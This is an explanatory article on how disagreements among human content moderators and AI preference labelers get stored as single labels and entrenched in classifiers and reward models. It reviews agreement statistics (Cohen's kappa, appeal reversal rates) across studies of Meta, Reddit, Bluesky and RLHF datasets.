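# Inconsistent human reviewer rulings becoming entrenched in AI training data

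## What is a reviewer's ruling, and how does it become training data?

Social media companies pay people to decide whether posts stay up. AI companies pay people to pick the better of two answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt. Each of these decisions is a ruling, which is one human reviewer's verdict on one case. Companies keep the rulings because software that learns from examples needs a great many of them. A ruling stored for training is called a label. Software trained on the labels then handles later cases, often with no person involved.

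Reviewers disagree, though, and in some cases a different reviewer would have given a different label. Entrenchment happens when a company stores the ruling it happened to get and reuses it to decide other people's cases. How far this goes depends on what companies store and how they use it, which is easiest to see by following single cases from start to finish.

### A borderline post

Suppose someone writes "you absolute clown, never leave the house again" under a photo of a person who may or may not be a friend. A classifier, which is a program that estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, gives the comment a score of 0.55 for bullying. (The comment and its score are invented. The route it takes is a common one.)

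*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes this arrangement formally. The operator picks two cutoffs. When the framework is applied to moderation, posts that score below the lower cutoff stay up automatically, posts above the upper one come down automatically, and the rest go to a person, which is called escalation. With cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.9, the comment goes to a person.

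Muric and Minton also work out which posts are most worth a reviewer's time. If the scores are accurate probabilities, an automatic decision on a post with score *p* is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. That is 5% for a post at 0.95 and 45% for the clown comment. An operator who wants the most correct decisions from a fixed review budget should therefore give reviewers the posts closest to 0.5. As a side effect, the new rulings in the training data come mostly from the cases where the evidence is weakest. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right, so cases sent to people add nothing to the expected number of errors. This simplifies the algebra but leaves out the possibility that matters most here, that a reviewer is wrong or that two reviewers would disagree.

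Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives each reviewer a queue of posts to evaluate, according to its *How review teams work*, updated in November 2024. The company cites bullying as an example of a policy that software handles badly, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Such a post goes to a team with the right language and subject knowledge, which can escalate it to specialists. If the reviewer who gets the clown comment reads it as an attack, they remove it, even though a colleague would have read it as banter.

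The simplest kind of record keeps only the comment's text and a 1 for "violates". It omits the reviewer's hesitation and the opinion of the colleague, whom nobody asked. At the next training run, the standard method for a yes-or-no classifier compares the comment's score with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the score closer to the label. The push on the score is proportional to the gap between the two. This comment scored 0.55, so a label of 1 pushes the score up in proportion to a gap of 0.45, while a label of 0 would have pushed it down in proportion to a gap of 0.55. The two reviewers would therefore have moved the classifier in opposite directions by about the same amount. The scores of similar comments move too, because the same weights produce the scores for all posts. One label among millions changes those scores very little, but many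 labels that lean the same way change them a good deal.

### Meta's account of its own practice

Meta has publicly described this loop several times. King and Gotimer (2020) wrote in *How We Review Content* that the company's systems may remove a post when they rate a violation as near-certain and otherwise rank it for human review, and that the AI relies on "a large amount of training data from reviews done by our teams". Meta (2022) added that one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. When the prediction is weak, reviewers make the final decision and the model learns from it.

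*How Meta prioritizes content for review*, a page Meta updated on November 12, 2024, states: "Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology." It adds that reviewers once spent most of their time on user reports, many of them trivial or clearly harmless, and that many of those decisions "weren't that useful" for improving the software. Meta now ranks posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate a policy, which leaves reviewers with more nuanced and novel posts. So Meta changed the queue partly to get better training data, and reviewers now spend more of their time on cases where a second reviewer is more likely to disagree.

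The sentence about every decision is a summary for the public, so it supports only limited conclusions. It leaves open how much one ruling counts, whether Meta checks a ruling before training on it, and what happens to the label when an appeal overturns the decision.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the reviewing. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that such models now handle roughly half of the requests that used to go to human moderators, and that Meta trained them on past decisions by human reviewers. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) describes the training material more narrowly, saying it included, "among other things", reviewers' decisions in appeals. Both articles retell the same Financial Times story, so they count as one source. If the report is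 right, the old rulings have become more important, because fewer new human decisions come in to dilute or contradict them.

### A preference pair

Rulings on AI answers go through more steps before they become training data. A labeler reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and chooses the better one using written instructions, which serve the same purpose as a platform's content rules. If the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, for example, no fact settles which answer is better. The two answers and the labeler's choice form a preference pair.

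Labelers comparing two responses can often record how strongly they prefer one, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback. Anthropic's early interface, for example, had an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with no option for a tie. In practice, nearly everyone then reduces the answer to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", so a labeler who very slightly preferred A and one who found B unreadable leave the same record.

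The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two answers. The chance that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training works in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and looking for scores that would have made them likely.

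The formula treats a single ruling as if every labeler would have agreed with it. If 100 labelers judged the same pair and 70 chose A, the best-fitting lead for A would be about 0.85 points, and the formula would reproduce the 70–30 split. If only one labeler judged the pair and chose A, the formula on its own would have no best-fitting lead, because a bigger lead always fits a single choice better. Only the other pairs in the data and any limits the developer imposes keep the lead from growing indefinitely.

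The developer then trains the model people will talk to by rewarding it for answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert objects that one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeler's culture and the design of the form, and that developers then "optimize hard against that number". He also points out that preferences shift during and after labeling, which is a problem for a method that collects a choice once and trains on it repeatedly.

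### Where the ruling ends up

The ruling on the clown comment slightly changed a classifier's weights, and with them the scores it gives to many similar comments. Nobody can find the ruling by inspecting the weights, and correcting the label in the database does nothing until somebody retrains the classifier. The goldfish ruling changed the weights of a reward model, which grades answers but does not write them, so it reaches the public only through a second model trained on those grades. To undo it, a developer has to correct the label, retrain the reward model and then retrain the second model.

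A company can also store the whole ruling in a bank of past decisions and look it up when a similar case arrives. The basic version is a match bank. According to Meta's 2022 description, its software acts on a new post that matches, or nearly matches, one already found to break the rules. The software can therefore repeat a single mistaken ruling on every copy of a post.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate bank built at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese platform. Each entry holds the original post, a structured summary, the label, the reason for the decision and its own similarity threshold. When a new post comes in, the program summarises it in the same format, finds the 16 most similar entries and discards those that fall short of their thresholds. It gives the post the most common label among the remaining entries, using average similarity to break ties.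 If none remain, it sends the post to a human reviewer.

Such a bank is attractive because people can edit it. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had labeled at four levels of risk. A policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. After the team updated the affected entries, the bank's average recall (the share of each category's posts that it correctly identified) fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. Recall for a model that stored its knowledge in fine-tuned weights fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. These are the developers' own figures, from one policy area. They also concern a deliberate policy change, where someone knew which labels had to change, whereas a mistaken ruling has to be found before anyone can correct it.

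The bank still depends partly on trained weights. The program that writes the structured summaries was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, and it stays frozen when the policy changes. Annotators marked which phrases matter and what each post claims, but did not assign a level of risk. Deciding which phrases matter still requires judgment, and editing the bank does not change what the program learned from those decisions.

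### Measuring agreement

To know how many stored labels depend on who happened to be working, a company can give the same cases to two reviewers. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which they give the same ruling. Suppose two moderators each go through the same 100 posts:

| | B removes | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A removes** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **A keeps** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
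| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 posts, so the agreement rate is 80%. But each of them keeps three posts in four, and two people who did so at random would both remove a post 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and both keep it 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). They would therefore agree 62.5% of the time by chance.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered. The usual statistic for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

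$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.47$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups of reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing rulings and graded scales. The table shows why correcting for chance is worthwhile. B would have kept 10 of the 25 posts that A removed, so a user whose post A removed had a 40% chance of a different outcome with B, which the 80% figure does not show.

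Kappa also has a weakness. When nearly all cases fall into one category, it can be low even if reviewers almost always agree. For *PairPref*, a test of whether AI assistants can tell when to set aside a user's remembered preference, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two annotators check 400 test situations. When asked whether the request in each situation sounded natural and could be answered, one annotator said yes to 397 and the other to 394, and their three and six rejections did not overlap. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010, slightly worse than chance. On whether the preference applied in the situation, a question designed to have an even split of yes and no answers, the same annotators had 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985.

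The annotators had almost nothing to disagree about on the first question, so the near-zero kappa doesn't show that they were careless. But their answers contain no evidence that they would pick out the same exceptions, which is what moderators are there to do. On a platform where one post in a hundred breaks the rules, two reviewers could keep everything and agree perfectly without catching a single violation. An agreement rate and a kappa are therefore best read together, alongside the number of cases in each category.

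### Noise, error and correctness

Neither statistic distinguishes random noise from systematic error. Random noise, such as a slip of the mouse or an arbitrary decision at the end of a shift, follows no pattern a model could learn. Systematic error is a departure from the intended standard that recurs in similar cases. For example, if a reviewer removes every post containing a certain slang word, whatever the context, a classifier can learn to associate that word with removal. Lambert makes the same point about preference data, where subtle but systematic biases "sail straight from the data into the model".

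Kappa can even rise when disagreements become more systematic. If the 80 agreements stay the same but A removes the post in all 20 disagreements, A removes 35 posts in total and B removes 15. Reviewer A is now stricter, which is a pattern a model can learn, yet expected agreement drops to 60.5% and kappa rises slightly, to 0.49. Evenly split disagreements can also be systematic, since A may be removing ten insults that B tolerates while B removes ten political jokes that A tolerates.

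Agreement also measures consistency, not correctness. Reviewers are consistent when they give the same ruling on the same case, and correct when the ruling is the one the policy calls for. Two reviewers who misread the rules in the same way can still have a kappa of 1. In the PairPref study, Lu and colleagues rewrote some of the situations before the two annotators saw them. For 16 of the 200 pairs of situations, both annotators independently decided that the stored labels, which had been written for the earlier wording, were the wrong way round. Even so, the team treated the reversals as a reason to review those pairs rather than relabel them automatically. That seems right, because two people agreeing against a label is good evidence that the label is wrong, but not proof.

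Companies face the same difficulty when they report error rates, because counting mistakes requires somebody to decide what the right ruling was. Meta says that its newest moderation systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes that figure beside complaints from Meta employees, who told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, wrongly take down posts, and have particular trouble in languages other than English. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the system. Meta's statement does not say whether the 13 percent figure comes from that comparison. If it does, any mistake those reviewers share counts as a right answer, and a model that copies it scores better.

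## How often do content moderators disagree?

In two small audits, moderators who separately judged the same comment gave different rulings roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time. The rate across all posts on a platform is much lower, because most posts plainly break no rule. Researchers can also search moderation logs for decisions that another moderator reversed, or count successful appeals. Each method picks up different disagreements. The largest study uses logs and mostly covers people correcting bots.

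### Reversals in Reddit's logs

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules, which volunteer moderators enforce. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits that had opted to publish them. In these logs, 783 people and 67 bots made 4,272,178 decisions to approve or remove about 3.7 million comments. The researchers excluded everything after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderate.

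A case counts as disputed when at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions on it. One dispute began when AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules each community writes for it, removed a comment containing "europoor" because the word was on a racism filter. The writer was joking about body fat, and a human restored the comment. In another subreddit, a filter for transgender topics caught the word "entrenched" because it contains the letters "tren".

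Moderators disputed at most about 8% of the comments, or one in thirteen, although the paper's headline finding is one case in seven. The paper's figure, 13.54%, is the share of moderation actions that belonged to disputed cases (578,251 of 4.3 million). Every disputed case involves at least two actions, so there were at most about 289,000 disputed cases.

Most of these disputes were between a bot and a human. Alipour and colleagues sorted them by who acted first and who acted last. In 87.00%, a bot acted first and a human acted last. Another 7.79% went from human to human, 4.47% from bot to bot and 0.73% from human to bot. In 93.46% of the bot-to-human sequences, a human approved the comment directly after the bot removed it.

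The paper also puts the share of disputed cases involving only human moderators at 53.86%, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown. A case involving only humans must begin and end with a human, so such cases can make up at most 7.79% of the total. The 53.86% seems to be a share of actions rather than cases, because the counts behind it and the remaining 46.14% add up to the 578,251 actions. The discrepancy remains even then, because such a small share of cases could contain more than half the actions only if each had nearly 28 approvals and removals on average.

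A likelier explanation is that 53.86% is the share of actions *taken by humans* within disputed cases. When a human approves a comment that a bot removed, each has taken one action, so a set made up mainly of such pairs would split close to half and half. Disputes between humans would raise the human share slightly. With two actions per case, the four percentages above imply a human share of 51.7%, which is close to 53.86%. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but if it is right, bots were involved in more than nine in ten disputes, rather than the almost half reported in the paper's abstract. Humans contradicted other humans on well under 1% of the comments.

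That last figure is a poor measure of how often two people would agree, because the log records a dispute only if a second moderator reviews the case and changes the outcome. AutoModerator removed a comment that began "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators in political subreddits rarely reversed removals of this kind. They may have approved of the removals or never seen them. Some reversals also involve no difference of opinion. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and a team may take down a thread temporarily and then restore it. The 24 subreddits are mostly political or controversial, so their rates may not hold for the rest of Reddit.

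In 11,587 pairs of actions where one human moderator reversed another, the second had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. That may be right, but the log looks the same whether or not the senior moderator's decision was correct. The study treats the last action as the correct answer, and a company training a classifier on such logs might do the same.

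The team then tested whether six language models could predict that last action on a sample of 24,000 cases. The team gave each model the subreddit's name, description and rules, and the comment. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives approvals and removals equal weight. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on an evenly split set.

| Type of case | Llama 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
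|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The models had more trouble with disputes between humans than with disputes with bots, which were nearly as easy as undisputed human decisions. If a bot wrongly flags the word "entrenched", the mistake is visible in the text. The undisputed bot cases were as hard as the human disputes, perhaps because some were errors nobody corrected, or because the removal depended on something outside the text, such as the age of the account.

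Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not be enough. The six they tested were mostly small, and newer ones may well score higher. But when two moderators disagree, a model that sides with the first is marked wrong only because the second made the final decision. Understanding the comment better does not remove that problem.

### Moderators who judge the same comments again

An audit avoids the main weakness of logs by ensuring that a second person reviews each comment. Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), in *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, combined a survey about moderation habits with a task in which participants judged forum comments. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a tool that sends contentious cases to a panel, reports the results. Of 222 comments that two moderators rated, the pair disagreed on 23%, and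 Fleiss' kappa was 0.46. These figures imply that raters would have agreed on about 57% of comments by chance.

The second audit comes from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) mainly studied whether ordinary members agreed with the moderators. They surveyed 798 members about reported comments, after a pilot survey in which moderators checked that the form gave enough context. *Venire* gives two figures for how often the moderators disagreed with each other, 16% in its introduction and 13% in its review of earlier work. The 13% figure is safer to use because it comes with a sample size of 134 comments. At that size, the two figures differ by about four comments.

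These samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. If the comments are treated as a random sample, the 13% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 20%, and the 23% with a true rate of about 18% to 29%. The difference between the two subreddits may therefore be smaller than ten percentage points. Both audits also cover a single discussion forum with volunteer moderators, who may work quite differently from a company's paid staff.

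Both audits also compared the moderators' new rulings with what had happened to the comments. Koshy and colleagues give mismatch rates of 28% and 26%, but they seem to have swapped the two audits' rates. The 26% comes from 1,020 ratings of 798 comments, which matches the 2019 audit, where 222 comments got a second rating. Either way, more than a quarter of the new rulings in each audit differed from the original decision. This comparison is the more worrying one for training data, because a platform would have stored the original decision.

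Agreement rates also depend on what reviewers are asked. In a review of earlier research, Koshy and colleagues cite Lampe and Resnick's study of Slashdot, a technology news site that asked moderators to check each other's decisions. The checkers rated 92% of the decisions fair, but a moderator can consider a decision fair even if they might have made a different one. A company that asks its quality checkers whether a ruling is acceptable will probably get a higher agreement rate than one that hides the first ruling and asks for a fresh one.

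### Ten opinions on each removed post

Two raters can give the same rulings on a comment that nearly everyone would remove and one that only about half would. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) gave each post to ten raters, though these were paid crowdworkers rather than moderators. The 448 posts were Arabic items that Facebook had removed, most of them about Israel and Palestine, and their writers had submitted them after an open call in May 2021.

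The annotators, all from Arab countries, did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had removed them. They used a translated summary of Facebook's rules to mark whether each post broke any of them, and then marked whether they personally thought it should come down. The researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of those right.

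Fleiss' kappa was 0.522 when the annotators applied the rules and 0.366 when they gave their own opinion. This gap overstates how much the written rules helped, because kappa is lower when judgments are split more unevenly, even if the disagreement rate is the same. Annotators saw a violation in 40.6% of their judgments but personally favoured removal in only 28.8%. These figures imply that two randomly chosen annotators would differ on about 23% of posts when applying the rules and about 26% when giving their opinion.

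Disagreement was concentrated in some of the posts. All ten annotators saw a violation in 44 posts and none did in 125, so they agreed unanimously on well over a third of the collection. They split 5–5 or 6–4 on 15% of the posts. If a single reviewer had ruled on each of those, the stored label would have depended mostly on which reviewer got the post.

The annotators also often disagreed with Facebook. For 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten annotators saw no violation, although Facebook had removed every post. The annotators saw one post, a prayer for Hamas founder Ahmed Yassin, as harmless. Facebook bans support for people and groups involved in terrorist activity and may have read the prayer as such support. Magdy and colleagues had no non-Arab annotators for comparison, so they could not tell whether the gap was cultural or whether users in general read the rules differently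 from Facebook.

The 53% is also not an estimate of Facebook's error rate, because people chose which posts to send in. They did so during a public campaign against the company's moderation, and 93% of them described Facebook as highly biased. People who accepted that their posts had broken the rules had little reason to take part.

### Easy and hard posts on Bluesky

Agreement rates depend heavily on which posts researchers select. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built a test set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers first practised on 100 posts and wrote down rules for the awkward cases. They then independently judged each post in the test set safe or unsafe under Bluesky's definitions, and a third decided any disagreement that discussion did not settle. Cohen's kappa was 0.813, far higher than the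 0.46 in the 2019 audit or the 0.522 in the Arabic study. However, the 4,000 posts consist of four very different sets of 1,000.

| Set of posts | Initial disagreements | Finally judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31 | 2.7% |
| Labeled as harmful by Bluesky | 163 | 83.7% |
| Unlabeled, but most similar to the labeled ones | 120 | 34.6% |
| From verified organizations | 0 | 0.0% |

The two authors disagreed about only about 3% of the random posts, but those 31 posts outnumbered the 27 that the team finally judged unsafe. Nearly all the agreement was on posts that needed no moderator. Similarly, the overall kappa was raised by a thousand posts from news outlets, universities and similar accounts, which nobody found difficult. Among the posts that Bluesky had labeled, kappa would be only about 0.40, assuming that the final decisions split the disputed posts evenly between safe and unsafe.

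Most of the disagreements were over rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky leaves these three categories to human moderators, while software applies its labels for pornography, gore and self-harm. The two people were therefore most likely to disagree about the posts that most need human judgment, even though they shared a set of written rules. They also judged each post without the conversation around it, which might have helped a moderator tell an insult from a joke.

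The researchers also looked at posts that Bluesky had labeled and on which two AI models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave different answers. Two of the researchers independently chose which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Kappa fell to 0.27 for this choice, and was 0.25 when they chose which model had cited the better policy passages to support its answer. When one model classified a post as rude and the other classified it as safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

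The drop from 0.813 to 0.27 doesn't measure how much harder these posts were, because the two figures come from different tasks. In the task that produced 0.27, the authors chose among four options, and the team had kept only cases on which two models had disagreed. But platforms make a similar selection when they escalate cases that software cannot settle. If these results carry over, one reviewer's answer to an escalated case is weak evidence of what another reviewer would have decided.

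### Counting appeals

Platforms rarely publish how often their reviewers disagree, but many report how often they reverse moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose how many complaints they receive about these decisions and how many of the disputed decisions they reverse. The reversal rate is the second number divided by the first, so it is easy to misread as the share of all moderation decisions that were reversed.

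Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform restores 200 posts. It has reversed 40% of the appealed removals but only 2% of all removals. Neither figure measures how often a second reviewer would disagree, because no second reviewer has looked at the other 9,500 posts. People probably appeal more often when they think they have a good case, so 40% is likely too high an estimate for all removals. The 2% figure counts every unappealed removal as if a second reviewer had agreed with it. A simpler appeal form could change both numbers without any moderator ruling differently.

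A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. In the Arabic study, people had appealed 67% of the removals, and only 16 appeals, about 5%, succeeded. Magdy and colleagues report 3.6%, which is the share of all 448 posts. The annotators' votes make it doubtful that Facebook's first decisions were nearly always sound, at least under the annotators' reading of the rules, even though so few were reversed. The appeal reviewers may have shared the first reviewers' interpretation, or nobody may have reconsidered the posts, since the paper counts refused and ignored appeals together.

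Appeals also miss posts that moderators wrongly left up, because the people who wrote them have no reason to complain. In the Bluesky study, the annotators judged about a third of the unlabeled lookalike posts unsafe. Moderators may have seen those posts and let them stand, or nobody may have checked them.

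## How often do people who compare AI answers disagree?

In most published studies, two people who independently pick the better of two AI answers agree about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Part of the spread comes from how researchers treat ties and disputes. The same set of rulings can yield an agreement rate of 59% or 93%, depending on that choice.

### Early figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

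In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked hired labelers to pick the best of four texts. In one task, the texts continued a passage from a book, and labelers chose the most positive and happy continuation. In the other, the texts summarized a Reddit post. When two of the authors labeled a sample themselves, they agreed with each other 62% of the time on the continuations and 61% on the summaries. Guessing would have given 25%.

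The hired labelers agreed much less, but the paper gives conflicting figures for them. According to the main text, the authors agreed with the labelers on 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries. A table in the appendix gives those two figures as the agreement between labelers, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between authors and labelers. The table is probably right, because its margin of error for the 38% and 46% is two percentage points, which suggests a larger sample than the 100 queries the authors labeled. Its figures for agreement between authors and labelers have margins of five points.

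For their next project, OpenAI researchers had labelers choose between only two summaries and supervised them more closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes detailed instructions, a shared chat room, regular feedback and the firing of the lowest-performing workers. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, and with the researchers on about 73%. On the summaries that the researchers had labeled most heavily, labelers matched a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers matched each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The remaining disagreement is therefore hard to attribute to workers misunderstanding the job.

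The rate stayed in this range when OpenAI moved from summaries to requests of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers, and it evidently did not make labelers more uniform.

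Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on the assistant data the company collected in 2022. Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it did not select them for agreement.

### Newer datasets

Companies often publish only the combined verdict for each preference pair, which hides the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual rulings behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. They could choose either answer or a tie, and say whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer separately, from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the annotator's choice.

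Zhang and colleagues call a pair of answers "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all of them recorded ties or only slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The disagreement was stronger in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, where each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

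For both datasets the researchers also report a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that takes into account how far apart two rulings are:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance observed}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

The agreement score squares the distance between two annotators' ratings on a five-point scale. If one finds A much better and the other finds B much better, they are four points apart, and their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. MultiPref's score was 0.268, meaning that the average squared distance between two annotators was 73% of what chance would produce. HelpSteer2's score was 0.389, which puts the distance at 61% of chance.

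Other recent studies are much smaller. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students judging each pair. Students could choose A, B or no preference, and the two students made the same choice on 59% of the pairs. The instructions were vague about what made an answer good because the researchers wanted to leave room for personal interpretation.

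Agreement was higher in *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about generating Chinese training data automatically. Three PhD students judged 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 80%. Jin and colleagues describe 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work. Six language models judged the same pairs and agreed with each other on about 90% to 96%. One student agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of the pairs but with the other two students on only 79% and 80%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' choices reliably reflect human preferences, but the models may instead share habits that people do not. Dsouza and Kovatchev, who also found that models agreed with each other more than people did, warn that this may be a sign of bias and a lack of diversity.

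Expertise does not seem to remove the disagreement. In *MedSonor* (2026), physicians compared answers from a medical AI system that uses clinical audio with those of six other models. The comparisons were for evaluation, not training, but the task was the same as a preference labeler's. Only 18 of the 630 comparisons went to more than one physician. On those, pairs of physicians gave the same ruling (win, tie or loss) 59.6% of the time. The two senior physicians agreed 52.9% of the time (9 of 17 comparisons). Because so few comparisons were shared, the 95% interval for the 59.6% rate is wide, from 46.0% to 73.8%.

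Doctors may find it easier to agree on whether an answer is correct than on which of two answers is better. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. The raw rate makes agreement look stronger than it was because some of the models were nearly always wrong. Only 13.6% of one model's answers were correct, and two doctors who approved that share at random would agree about 76% of the time. For the physicians in *MedSonor*, chance agreement across three options would be at least a third if they used the options in similar proportions, so their kappa could be no higher than about 0.39. Because the sample is small, it is unclear whether the gap between 0.39 and 0.61 is real.

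| Source | Task and options | Who was compared | Agreement | Removed before counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Happiest of 4 continuations | Two authors | 62% | Nothing |
| | | Two labelers | 38% | Nothing |
| | | Author and labeler | 44% | Nothing |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of 4 summaries | Two authors | 61% | Nothing |
| | | Two labelers | 46% | Nothing |
| | | Author and labeler | 38% | Nothing |
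| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of 2 summaries | Two labelers | 72% | Comparisons where either person was indifferent* |
| | | Researcher and labeler | 73% | Same |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Two training labelers | 72.6% | Tasks that labelers skipped as very unclear |
| | | Two held-out labelers | 77.3% | Same |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Better of 2 chat replies | Researcher and crowdworker | About 63% | Crowdworkers' weakest preferences |
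| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | A, B or tie, with strength | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% of pairs diverging | Nothing |
| HelpSteer2, from Zhang and colleagues | Separate scores from 1 to 5 | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% of pairs diverging | Nothing |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | A, B or no preference | Two students | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 | Nothing |
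| Same pairs, filtered | Same | Same | 67%; weighted kappa 0.64 | The most disputed 13% of pairs |
| Jin and colleagues | A, B or tie | Two PhD students | 77% to 80% | Nothing |
| *MedSonor* | Win, tie or loss | Two physicians | 59.6% | Votes marked unjudgeable |

*Stiennon and colleagues state this rule for comparisons between labelers and researchers. They probably applied it to pairs of labelers too.

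### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table's agreement rates are highest for the PhD students and lowest for OpenAI's first labelers, but they are not a reliable ranking because the number of options alone can account for a large difference. Two labelers choosing among four summaries agreed 46% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's two replies. If people use all the options equally, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Correcting for chance then gives 0.28 for the summaries and 0.26 for the replies. By the same calculation, the 62% agreement between the OpenAI authors in 2019 is slightly better than the 73% that OpenAI reported a year later (0.49 against 0.46).

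How a study counts ties affects its agreement rate just as much. Dsouza and Kovatchev found 59% agreement when they counted it as a disagreement if one student chose an answer and the other had no preference. Their "soft" rate, which counts such cases as agreement, was 81%. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent.

The published figures are enough to estimate what the students would have scored under that rule. If the soft rate is 81%, the two students chose opposite answers on 19% of the pairs. On another 22% (the difference between 81% and 59%), exactly one student had no preference. "No preference" made up 20% of all rulings, so both students must have chosen it on about 9% of the pairs. They picked the same answer on the remaining 50% or so. Among pairs where both students picked a side, they therefore agreed 50 times out of 69, or about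 72%. OpenAI's labelers agreed at the same rate, although comparing their 72% with the students' 59% would make the students look less careful.

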